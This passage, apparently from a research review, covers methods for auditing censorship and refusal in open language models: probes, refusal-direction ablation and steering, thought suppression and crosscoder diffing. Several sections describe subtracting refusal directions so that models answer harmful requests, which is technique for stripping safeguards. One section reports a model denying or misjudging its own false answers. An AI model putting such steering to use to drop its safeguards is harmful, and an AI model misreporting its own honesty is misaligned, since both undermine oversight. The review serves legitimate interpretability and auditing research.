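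The prompt for plain text completion is more leading. It shows a "censored Chinese AI" avoiding the question and then introduces the reply of an "unbiased AI". A model could infer that the expected reply is critical of China and produce a familiar accusation. The scoring catches only some invented accusations, because others may not contradict any fact on the list. An auditor can estimate how often the model invents accusations by using the same prompt to ask about invented events. If the model also describes details of a massacre that never happened, its statements about real events deserve less trust.

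### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

An auditor can ask a model whether an answer is accurate instead of asking it for the missing facts. Casademunt and colleagues tested this on the Qwen models' ordinary answers, excluding those on which the measures of honesty disagreed. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a method's sensitivity and specificity in flagging untruthful answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

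| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini checks the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model checks it as another model's answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model is asked about its own last answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

When the prompt presented its answers as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and only 8% of the truthful ones. The smaller model flagged 96% of its untruthful answers but also 29% of its truthful ones (standard error 9 points). When asked directly about its own last answer, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A model's denial that it has misled anyone is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't.

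These results suggest that the models hold information that conflicts with their answers, but recognising a false answer requires less knowledge than correcting it. A model could flag the claim that China has always protected Uyghur traditions because it resembles propaganda, even if the model has no information about what happened to those traditions.

The evidence from the probes is weaker than their accuracy suggests. The researchers trained them on 306 pairs that repeated the same assistant sentence, such as a true statement about the blue whale, after an instruction to give accurate information and after an instruction to give false information. On a general test of true and false answers, the probe for Qwen3-32B scored a randomly chosen false answer above a true one 61% of the time, and the probe for the smaller model did so 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Because the probes barely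 separate true from false on that test, their success on censored answers may come from detecting the tone of official statements. The team sees that success as further evidence that the models represent the truth internally.

### Looking for knowledge without an answer

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test called *activation fragmentation* that doesn't require the model to write anything. They reason that if a model knows a subject, replacing the subject's names with invented ones should change the model's activations in a consistent way.

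The test compares each question with an anonymised version, in which Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. For question *i*, it calculates

Δ*vᵢ* = *h*(*qᵢ*) − average of *h*(*aᵢ*),

where *h* is the model's average activation over the text at one layer, *qᵢ* is the original text and *aᵢ* its anonymised versions. The subtraction should remove most of what the texts share, such as grammar, and leave the effect of the names. The researchers then divide the differences into ten batches and calculate each batch's average direction, *d*. One of their measures is

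fragmentation = 1 − average of cos²(*d_a*, *d_b*),

where the average covers all pairs of batches. If every pair has a cosine of 0.9, fragmentation is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If every pair has a cosine of 0.3, it is 0.91. A low score means that the batches lie along nearly the same line.

The main experiment used ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 questions about authors researchers had invented for an earlier benchmark, so no model could have learned about them. Fragmentation was lower for Harry Potter in all ten models, by 0.69 on average (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible in this test with ten models).

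The size of that difference depends heavily on the layer. The researchers picked the layer with the largest gap for each measure. At layer 18, which they reported separately, the average gap is only 0.26, and two Qwen2.5 models show the opposite pattern. In a new run with nine models, the gap relative to the variation between models (Cohen's *d*) was 0.92, compared with 21.5 in the main result. The gap was still statistically significant, but the method is less decisive than it first appeared.

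The two sets of questions also differ in how much their names vary, which better measurements would not fix. The Harry Potter questions repeat the same few names, so the same replacements recur. The other questions concern many authors, each with a different replacement. That variety alone could make the differences point in different directions, even if the model knew every author. *Star Wars* gave a similar result to Harry Potter, but it too is one fictional world with a fixed cast. A fairer comparison would use questions about many real authors.

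The texts also contained the correct answers, so the models didn't have to recall them. When asked the Harry Potter questions normally, the ten models answered 4% to 32% correctly. The test may therefore detect familiarity with a subject rather than knowledge of any particular fact. But an auditor may need to know whether a model that is familiar with Tiananmen Square also knows about Tank Man.

It is much easier to tell a world-famous story from invented authors than to tell history that a model suppresses from history that a developer has erased. Suppressed and erased history both involve real names and well-known events that probably appeared somewhere in the model's training text.

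A second experiment, closer to this problem, applied five unlearning methods to three models. After one method, Llama-3-8B's answers no longer overlapped with the correct ones, but one measure of fragmentation had hardly changed, which is consistent with the method suppressing the knowledge without removing it. Across all the methods, however, higher fragmentation correlated with less recovery of the knowledge when the researchers gave examples in the prompt (−0.51). A related measure of spread correlated with more recovery when they changed the activations directly (+0.48). An auditor can't yet use either measure as a simple score for how much knowledge remains.

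### Models that never saw the text

Peleg and colleagues note that the ideal test would use a model trained from scratch on text that excludes the subject, but they consider this too expensive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had already trained such models for *Deep Ignorance*, to find out whether removing text about dangerous biology would keep a model from learning it. They published the filtered models and an unfiltered one for comparison.

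Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. A milder version sent some of those documents to a classifier that could restore them based on their meaning. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered models did much worse on the subject but showed no decline in their other abilities.

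The filtered models were also slow to learn the subject later. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards. Researchers can usually undo these safeguards within several hundred steps. This suggests that how quickly a model learns a subject could help to show whether the knowledge was absent or suppressed.

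Later work complicates that test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with filtered data needed only about 100,000 tokens. When they filtered the data and also trained the model against medical text at intervals during pre-training, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

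Slow relearning can therefore come from active suppression during pre-training, and fast relearning doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why filtering looks much weaker in the second. Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly without learning many facts. An auditor who uses this test should measure specific facts and compare the model with one whose training history is known.

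O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that a model has the knowledge if the prompt supplied the relevant facts. It also means that supplying documents with the question can make up for missing knowledge without retraining.

### One-sided training text

Training text can also cover a subject but give only one account of it. Waight and colleagues conclude from six studies, including a comparison across countries, that government control of the media already affects models in this way. They call this "institutional influence". A government that controls newspapers and broadcasters shapes what people publish, and developers then collect that text from the web and train on it.

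If a model's training text is one-sided and it has learned only the official account, asking it for an honest answer will produce that account again. The answer leaves out the same facts as a censored one, but the model is not suppressing anything.

Large developers usually train their models on text in many languages, so this extreme case is probably rare for famous events. It is more plausible for local events that only state media covered. Waight and colleagues warn that their results give governments a stronger incentive to control the media in the hope of shaping models.

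Auditors may be able to estimate a model's exposure to state media without its developer's data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents an open collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. According to the paper, no open study had systematically linked large web collections to the degree of state control over each outlet. Developers often start from similar web collections, so how common state media is on a topic would be a reasonable clue to what a model was trained on, though it would not show what a particular developer later removed.

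Some developers filter in the opposite direction. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language training text by topic to reduce state propaganda. One reason given is that Russian law suppresses alternative views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian text on those subjects tends to present only the state's position. If the model failed to describe that position fully, an auditor should test whether this documented filtering explains the gap before looking for a rule learned in post-training.

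### Does a less likely word mean a missing fact?

An informal test from April 2026 examined word probabilities in "uncensored" models, which are models altered to stop refusing. If such a model still gives a charged word an unusually low probability, it may have kept some of its original restrictions. This is a useful lead because altering a model to answer doesn't necessarily change how it describes events. However, a lower probability for one word is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact.

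Suppose two models complete the sentence "In June 1989, soldiers in Beijing … protesters" with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| killed | 50% | 60% |
| shot | 20% | 25% |
| massacred | 10% | 1% |
| other words | 20% | 14% |

Model B is a tenth as likely as model A to write "massacred", but it gives 86% of its probability to the three words for deadly violence, compared with 80% for model A. The models differ in tone, and an auditor who looked only at "massacred" would wrongly conclude that model B is less likely to describe deadly violence.

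Ordinary training can cause such a difference too, since it often teaches a model to prefer common or neutral words. A better test is to add up the probabilities of all the continuations that state the fact and compare the total with that of the continuations that deny or avoid it. The auditor can repeat this with several sentences, with the original model and with a matched event such as the Kent State shootings. If the altered model avoids strong words equally for both events, it probably has a cautious style. If it avoids them only for Beijing, the auditor should ask it for the facts directly and check whether its answers leave them out.

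## What do a model's internal activations reveal about its refusals?

Questioning a model can show that it contains facts it normally withholds, but not what happens inside it when it withholds them. Anyone with the weights can record the model's activations for every prompt. Most research of this kind starts with a simple calculation that compares the activations for prompts the model refuses with those for prompts it answers.

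### Directions and projections

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose that at one layer a model's activations average (4, 5) over the prompts it refuses and (1, 1) over the prompts it answers. The difference is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1:

*v* = (0.6, 0.8).

The *projection* of an activation *h* measures how far it lies along this direction:

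*h* · *v* = 0.6 × (first number) + 0.8 × (second number).

Refused prompts have an average projection of 6.4, and answered prompts have an average of 1.4. A new prompt with the activation (5, 3) has a projection of 5.4, so by this measure it looks more like the refused prompts.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers remove that component while the model is running:

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* = (5, 3) − 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.76, −1.32).

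The projection is now zero, and the later layers use the altered numbers. If the model starts answering prompts it used to refuse, the direction plays some part in its refusals. Researchers can also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of *v*, which should make it refuse more, or subtracting one, which should make it refuse less.

The method's weakness is that the difference between the two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If the refused prompts are all about Tiananmen Square and the answered ones are about cooking, the direction mixes refusal with subject and tone.

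### One refusal direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to safety refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. In each model, removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

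Later work has complicated this result. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. A model that no longer refuses a request can therefore still represent it as harmful.

*Refusal Steering* examined refusals of questions on Chinese politics in Qwen3-Next-80B, a large reasoning model from Alibaba. The ten largest numbers in the refusal vector made up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. The paper concludes that refusal is spread over many dimensions and not concentrated in a single direction. The measurement supports the first claim but not the second, because a vector spread over many dimensions still points in a single direction, as (0.6, 0.8) does in two dimensions.

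Many of those numbers may not matter much. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) set between 85% and 96% of the numbers in safety-refusal vectors to zero in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, and the vectors kept most of their effect on three smaller models.

Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to any restriction. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared harmful requests with two such cases, ambiguous questions and questions about things that don't exist. They reduced the problem of mixed differences by giving both prompts in a pair the same template. For example, one pair has a question about who wrote a real novel and the same question about an invented one, and another has a request for a tutorial on picking a lock and one for a tutorial on drafting a meal plan. Directions from these pairs changed the behaviour of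 Qwen3-4B more than directions from unrelated collections of prompts, which suggests that careful matching is worth the effort.

The three directions overlapped only slightly. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2,560) in absolute value, so the overlap is probably real. But even at the largest cosine, only about 4% (0.19²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

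Even this small overlap can affect a model's answers. When the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model replied that it did not recall such a character. After they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Weakening a model's refusals can therefore make it invent answers, as in the earlier example about Tibet.

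Directions like these might eventually help auditors distinguish a real lack of knowledge from a restriction. But Itai and colleagues tested only two small models in English and used no political prompts, so their results don't show where a political refusal would fall.

### What does a correlation with refusal establish?

If a direction captures refusal, a prompt's projection onto it should predict whether the model will refuse. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested this on eight models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and 01.AI. They sampled the opening words of several responses to each prompt and scored them from −1 (full compliance) to 1 (full refusal) by checking for set phrases. The correlation between projection and refusal score ranged from 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.95 for Llama-2-7B. *Refusal Steering*, which used a judge model's scores instead of set phrases,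 reports a correlation of 0.835 at the best layer.

A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half the variation in refusal scores, and 0.95 for about 90%. But both studies mixed very different kinds of prompts. Cyberey and Evans combined harmful requests with harmless ones, and *Refusal Steering* combined prompts about Chinese politics with mathematics, programming and everyday conversation.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 political prompts and none of 100 ordinary ones. A projection that only separates political prompts from ordinary ones would have a correlation of 0.90 with refusal, but it would not identify which ten political prompts the model answers. The correlation among political prompts alone would be much more informative. Both teams also chose the layer partly because its correlation was high, so their figures are probably somewhat too high.

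Steering gives better evidence because the request stays the same, so its subject can't explain a change in the response. When Cyberey and Evans steered Llama-3.1-8B away from refusal, its average probability of refusing harmful requests in one benchmark fell from 92% to 11%. Steering it towards refusal raised the probability for ordinary instructions from 1% to 93%. Llama-2-7B normally wrote a haiku when asked, but when steered towards refusal it declined on ethical grounds.

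Steering can also show how wide a range of subjects a direction affects. *Refusal Steering* added its vector while the model answered questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing. Refusals rose from 25% to nearly 50%, with little change on general prompts. This suggests that a direction learned mainly from Chinese politics also affects other political subjects. However, the political questions may instead have already been closer to being refused than the general prompts, so the same vector caused more refusals among them.

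### When a reasoning model skips its reasoning

Cyberey and Evans also studied three reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models. They used 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, along with harmful and harmless prompts. The models often left the reasoning section empty on the sensitive prompts, which the researchers call "thought suppression":

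| Model size | Skipped reasoning, harmful prompts | Skipped reasoning, sensitive prompts | Refused, sensitive prompts | Skipped and refused, sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 5% | 75% | 32% | 31% |
| 32 billion | 3% | 75% | 44% | 42% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most 3% of harmless prompts. When they refused a sensitive prompt, they nearly always skipped it, as in the crawl of DeepSeek-R1-70B. They also skipped it on another 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts without using any refusal phrase, and many of these answers repeated official positions. Outright refusals were most common on Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests, while answers with neither reasoning nor a refusal were most common on Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang.

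These rates are hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding of censorship in at most 0.3% of the distilled models' responses. Language probably doesn't explain the difference, because the examples Cyberey and Evans publish are also in English. The prompts differed, but their format may matter more, as it may have for R1 on AWS. Cyberey and Evans opened the reasoning section and let the model close it immediately. If Naseh and colleagues instead followed DeepSeek's advice to add a line break that makes the model reason, that probably prevented much of the censorship.

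To find a direction for thought suppression in the 7-billion-parameter model, Cyberey and Evans compared the probabilities of two next tokens, one that starts the reasoning and one that leads to its immediate end. They describe the correlation between these probabilities and the activations' projection onto the direction as high, but show it only in a chart. A high correlation is unsurprising because the model computes the probabilities from those same activations.

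The effect of steering is more informative. Without steering, the model refused to say what happened in China on 4 June 1989. When it was steered against thought suppression, it reasoned about the question and described pro-democracy protests and a violent crackdown, but wrongly gave 4 June as the day the protests began.

Other examples show the limits of this method. The steered model reasoned about a request for code words to mock Xi Jinping but still refused it, so empty reasoning is not the only cause of its refusals. When asked for arguments for Taiwan's independence, the strongly steered model said that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, which is actually the year the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. Cyberey and Evans present this answer as the model recognising Taiwan as independent, but the answer rests on a false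 claim, so steering did not recover knowledge here.

### When does a probe's accuracy mean something?

A probe tests whether the activations contain enough information to tell two kinds of prompt apart, which is a simpler question than the one steering addresses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that finding information in a network does not settle what one may conclude from it.

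Frank trained probes on 24 sensitive prompts about China and 24 control prompts, and they separated the two sets perfectly in all nine models and at every layer tested. Frank then trained the same kind of probe to tell food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. These probes were also perfect in the two models tested. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, probes in Qwen3-8B still fitted them perfectly from the third layer onwards.

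In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any three points that are not in a row, however they are labelled. In general, a linear classifier working with *d* numbers can separate *d* + 1 points under any labelling, unless the points all fit in fewer than *d* dimensions. Each Qwen3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, and there were only 48 prompts, so a perfect score was practically guaranteed.

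A probe should be tested on prompts it has not seen, so Frank trained it on five of the six sensitive topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 100% for three of the eight models. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. The probe therefore detects something that the sensitive topics share.

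The highest scores overstate accuracy for some models because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Across a band of layers fixed in advance, accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. Differences between models also amount to very few prompts. Frank suggests that reasoning training sharpened the representation in GLM-Z1, which scored 100%, but its lead over GLM-4-9B is about four prompts.

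It is also unclear what the sensitive topics have in common. If most of the control prompts were about other countries, a probe could generalise to new topics by recognising that a question is about China. Adding harmless questions about Chinese food or geography to the controls would test this. *Refusal Steering* included 562 general questions about China in one of its data sets, so that set is better for comparison.

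### Recognising a topic is not restricting it

A model can represent a topic as politically sensitive and still discuss it freely. Frank gives the example of Yi-1.5-9B, from 01.AI. Probes detected political content in its activations, but it refused none of the English political prompts and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. Cyberey and Evans found that a smaller Yi-1.5 model refused about two thirds of one set of harmful requests, so models of this family can refuse. Frank concludes that Yi's training never connected recognizing political topics to a rule for handling them.

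The conclusion is plausible, but Yi is a weak example. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with its data and reports no steering score for it. Yi could be answering with party talking points.

Comparing two other models gives stronger evidence for the same argument. Probes were 99.0% accurate on unseen topics for Qwen2.5-7B and 94.8% for GLM-4-9B, yet Qwen's Chinese answers were nearly all propaganda and GLM's were mostly accurate. An auditor who used probes to look for restricted models would flag both, along with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

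A follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), identifies the components that turn recognition of sensitive content into refusal. They are *attention heads*, small parts of a model that pass information between tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17 then responds to the sensitive words, and later heads strengthen the signal towards refusal.

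The evidence is statistically strong, but the effects are small. Giving the layer-17 head the activation it would have had for a matched harmless prompt closed only 1.1% of the measured gap between the two prompts. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent head left all 30 refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads together left 18. A broad intervention in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, reduced refusals only from 30 to 29. A real effect inside the model can therefore leave its visible behavior unchanged, so auditors need to check the generated answers too.

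### Does removing the direction restore the answer?

Removing a direction is a better test of cause than a probe because it changes the model and measures what happens. Frank tried this on GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, and a human reader classified 32 answers in each condition. The safety direction comes from harmful and harmless prompts:

| Classification | Unaltered models | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
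|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Fabricated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

With the political direction removed, accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a difference of two answers, and four answers were still evasive. If two answers became accurate and none became less accurate, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.5. These results are much weaker than Frank's summary that removing the direction eliminates censorship and produces accurate answers in these models.

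The improvement was also not specific to the political direction. When Frank removed that direction, the number of accurate or partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24. Removing the safety direction instead raised it to 25. There were also few refusals to remove. In a related test with 48 prompts, the three unaltered models refused five, two and three.

Qwen3-8B was a better subject because it refused more often. Removing a direction computed from prompts about Tiananmen Square ended its refusals of questions on that topic, which is good evidence that the direction helps cause them. But only 1% of the 96 new answers were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor, 20% gave the wrong date, and most of the rest were incoherent or generic. When the safety direction was removed instead, no answers described the wrong event, but the model still refused 35% of the time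 and gave no fully accurate answers.

Frank infers that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its restriction, but there are simpler explanations. A direction that separates Tiananmen prompts from other prompts will contain much of what identifies Tiananmen Square, so removing it could make the model fail to identify the subject. The intervention also went beyond removal, because Frank subtracted the component several times over. This left a component that pointed the opposite way and, at the strongest settings, was many times its original size. Political prompts probably have larger projections on the political direction than on the safety direction, so the two interventions disturbed the model by different amounts.

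Evidence from a larger Qwen model also suggests that a model can still state the facts after losing its refusal direction. In the study by Casademunt and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated more of the reference facts without its refusal direction. That test used a different direction and a different model, so it doesn't rule out entanglement between refusal and factual knowledge in Qwen3-8B.

A direction computed from all eight of Frank's topics had much less effect, lowering Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on 72 prompts from 23.6% to about 18.4%, a difference of about four prompts. The large effect on refusals therefore came from a direction for one topic, not from a general direction for political censorship. Frank repeated the Tiananmen test, using one set of prompts to choose the strength and another to measure the effect. The repeat could not confirm the result because the unaltered model already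 answered all ten measurement prompts.

As controls, Frank also tested directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction, which should have reduced refusals too if any disturbance would. Their largest effects on the refusal rate ranged from 2.8 percentage points in Qwen3-8B to 8.3 in Phi-4-mini. Frank describes the change in Phi-4-mini as a single prompt, but refusals rose from three to seven out of 48. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the largest control effect was 4.2 points, as large as the model's entire refusal rate. Only Qwen3-8B refused often enough for a convincing comparison. In that model, the broad political direction changed the outcome for about four prompts, compared with two for the strongest control.

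### Are political refusals a kind of safety refusal?

If a model handled questions about Tiananmen Square the same way as requests for a bomb recipe, its political and safety directions should be similar. In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed between −0.03 and 0.06 at every depth Frank reports. For Yi, it was between −0.14 and 0.06.

This shows that the two directions differ, but not that the mechanisms are separate. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default. In Qwen3-8B, removing the safety direction reduced political refusals even though the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.05. *Refusal Steering* found a similar connection in two 4-billion-parameter models. Steering cut their refusals of Chinese political questions from over 80% to about a third, but refusals of harmful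 requests also fell, from 99% to 55% in one model and from 98% to 78% in the other.

The same method cut the 80-billion-parameter model's political refusals from 92% to 24%, but the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. The researchers suggest that larger models represent different kinds of refusal more separately. Size may be part of the reason, but the apparent separation also depends on the method, since other ways of computing the vector lowered the same model's refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%.

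The measured similarity between political and safety directions can also depend on the prompts. With a narrow set of political prompts, GLM-4-9B's two directions had a cosine of 0.93 in an early layer, which would suggest that the model reuses its safety mechanism for politics. With a broader set, the cosine at the same layer was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.30. An auditor who used only one set could have confidently concluded that the model reuses the mechanism or that it doesn't, depending on the set.

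Small samples cause similar mistakes. Frank first estimated a cosine of 0.83 for Yi using eight pairs of safety prompts, but got 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, although the political directions are still based on only 24.

A direction's stability may itself be a useful clue. When Frank repeatedly resampled the political prompts, the direction in Qwen3-8B kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original in the middle and later layers. In GLM-4-9B, which mostly answers accurately, the similarity was between 0.55 and 0.80. This may mean that training had given Qwen3-8B a more definite political rule, but a handful of models are too few to establish the pattern.

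Frank also applied the political direction from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-9B. Its cosine with GLM's own direction was 0.004, and refusals went from five out of 48 to four. Frank takes this as evidence that the two models learned independent representations of political sensitivity. But the dimensions of separately trained models don't correspond, so the same list of numbers would mean something different in each model even if both had learned the same rule. An auditor therefore has to compute a new direction for every model, or use a method that learns features from two models together.

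## Can comparing two models' internals reveal differences nobody listed?

Computing a direction requires labelled prompts, so an auditor can only look for restrictions that somebody already suspects. *Model diffing* instead searches two models' activations for any differences between them. The name comes from "diff" tools, which show programmers the lines that changed between two versions of a program. If Qwen handles text about Tiananmen Square differently from Llama, the comparison might reveal this even if nobody had listed Tiananmen as a topic to check.

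### One dictionary for two models

The method builds on *sparse dictionaries*. A dictionary is a long list of *features*, each with its own direction in activation space. It describes an activation *x* as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

It is sparse because nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Suppose one feature stands for China and has the direction (1, 0), and another stands for refusal and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2.6, 0.8) is then 2 × China + 1 × refusal. Training finds, without labels, the directions that most closely reproduce millions of activations using only a few active features for each. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

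Comparing two separately trained models is harder, because their dimensions don't correspond. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *crosscoder* to get around this problem. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models that read the same text. Each feature has one strength, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each. If the second model's directions for China and refusal are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same strengths, 2 and 1, give the activation (−0.8, 2.6). The same two features explain both models' activations, even though the activations look unrelated.

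A feature belongs to only one model if its direction in the other has zero length. In an ordinary crosscoder this almost never happens exactly, so researchers use the relative length

*R* = ‖*d*_A‖ / (‖*d*_A‖ + ‖*d*_B‖),

which is close to 1 for features of model A, close to 0 for features of model B and about 0.5 for shared features.

### Why ordinary crosscoders favour shared features

A crosscoder has room for far fewer features than the models contain. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why training favors features that the models share. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 10 in each model where it appears, and training adds a penalty of 4 for each. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 12 and an exclusive one by only 6, so training fills the crosscoder with shared features first. The exclusive features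 it does learn tend to be broad and hard to interpret. In the models compared in the paper, these exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

The *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, or DFC, reserves space for differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into a set *I*_A for model A, a set *I*_B for model B and a shared set *I*_S. Training minimises

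*L* = Σ (‖*x*_A − *x̂*_A‖² + ‖*x*_B − *x̂*_B‖²) + *αL*_aux,

where the sum runs over the pairs of activations. The reconstruction *x̂*_A uses only features from *I*_A and *I*_S, and *x̂*_B uses only those from *I*_B and *I*_S. In words, the dictionary should reproduce both models' activations as closely as possible, but model B's errors have no influence on the features reserved for model A. The last term, with *α* = 0.03, puts features that have stopped activating back to work on the remaining error.

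In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, the DFC found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too. A likely cause is that researchers fix the size of the reserved sets in advance. The DFC would probably fill those sets even when comparing two copies of the same model, so the number of exclusive features is a poor measure of how much two models differ.

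### What the comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each comparison, they trained a DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from around the middle of the models, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of identical text and used the activation of the last token in each. The main dictionaries had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and about 200 active at a time.

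To test what a feature does, the researchers steered the models with it. A strength of 1 means adding the feature at the highest level seen in the training data, and negative strengths subtract it. These are the main results:

| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Defends the government's actions in 1989 | Describes the 1989 protests, which it normally refuses to discuss |
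| Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese foreign lending (three features) | Qwen3-8B | Brings up official positions unprompted | No clear effect |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Praises government policy | Answers with less censorship |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to supply song lyrics, mostly invented |

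Subtracting a feature gives better evidence about a model's normal behaviour than adding it. Subtracting the party-alignment feature removed Qwen's refusal, so the feature helps cause that refusal. Subtracting the American exceptionalism feature from Llama changed nothing obvious in its answers about the United States, which were already fairly balanced. That feature can make Llama produce boastful answers about America when added, but there is little evidence that it shapes the answers users ordinarily see.

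The DeepSeek result is a weaker replication than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model by retraining a Qwen3 model of the same size. Both models may have inherited the feature from Alibaba's pre-training.

After Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the party-alignment feature, Qwen3-8B described largely peaceful protests in 1989, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. This is evidence against Frank's view that the model's factual knowledge is entangled with its restriction, though they published selected examples without an accuracy rate. Answers can still be incomplete after the feature is subtracted. When they did this to the DeepSeek model and asked about China's population policies, it mentioned an ageing population and gender imbalance but left out forced abortions and sterilisations.

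### Checking cause and exclusivity

For a broader check, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the models on 30 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, at strengths from −4 to 4. Claude Opus 4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for alignment with the Chinese government and for coherence. Adding the feature raised Qwen's alignment score, subtracting it lowered the score, and the answers stayed coherent. This is good evidence that the feature has a causal effect beyond a few examples.

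The alignment scores are less informative about accuracy, because the scale runs from open discussion (1) through smooth refusal (3) to obvious propaganda (5) and doesn't check facts. A model that replaced a refusal with confidently made-up claims could score 1. The researchers also wrote the 30 prompts about subjects they already knew to be sensitive, so this part of the method depends on a topic list.

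Steering Llama with the feature had almost no effect, which the researchers take as further evidence that the feature is specific to Qwen. This result is informative only if they first translated the feature's direction into Llama's activation space. A DFC gives a Qwen feature no direction in Llama, so without that translation, steering would add nothing to Llama's activations.

The *exclusivity score* does include such a translation. The researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to carry a feature's direction across. They then steered each model with its own version on three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and Claude rated how similar the effects were:

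exclusivity = 6 − similarity.

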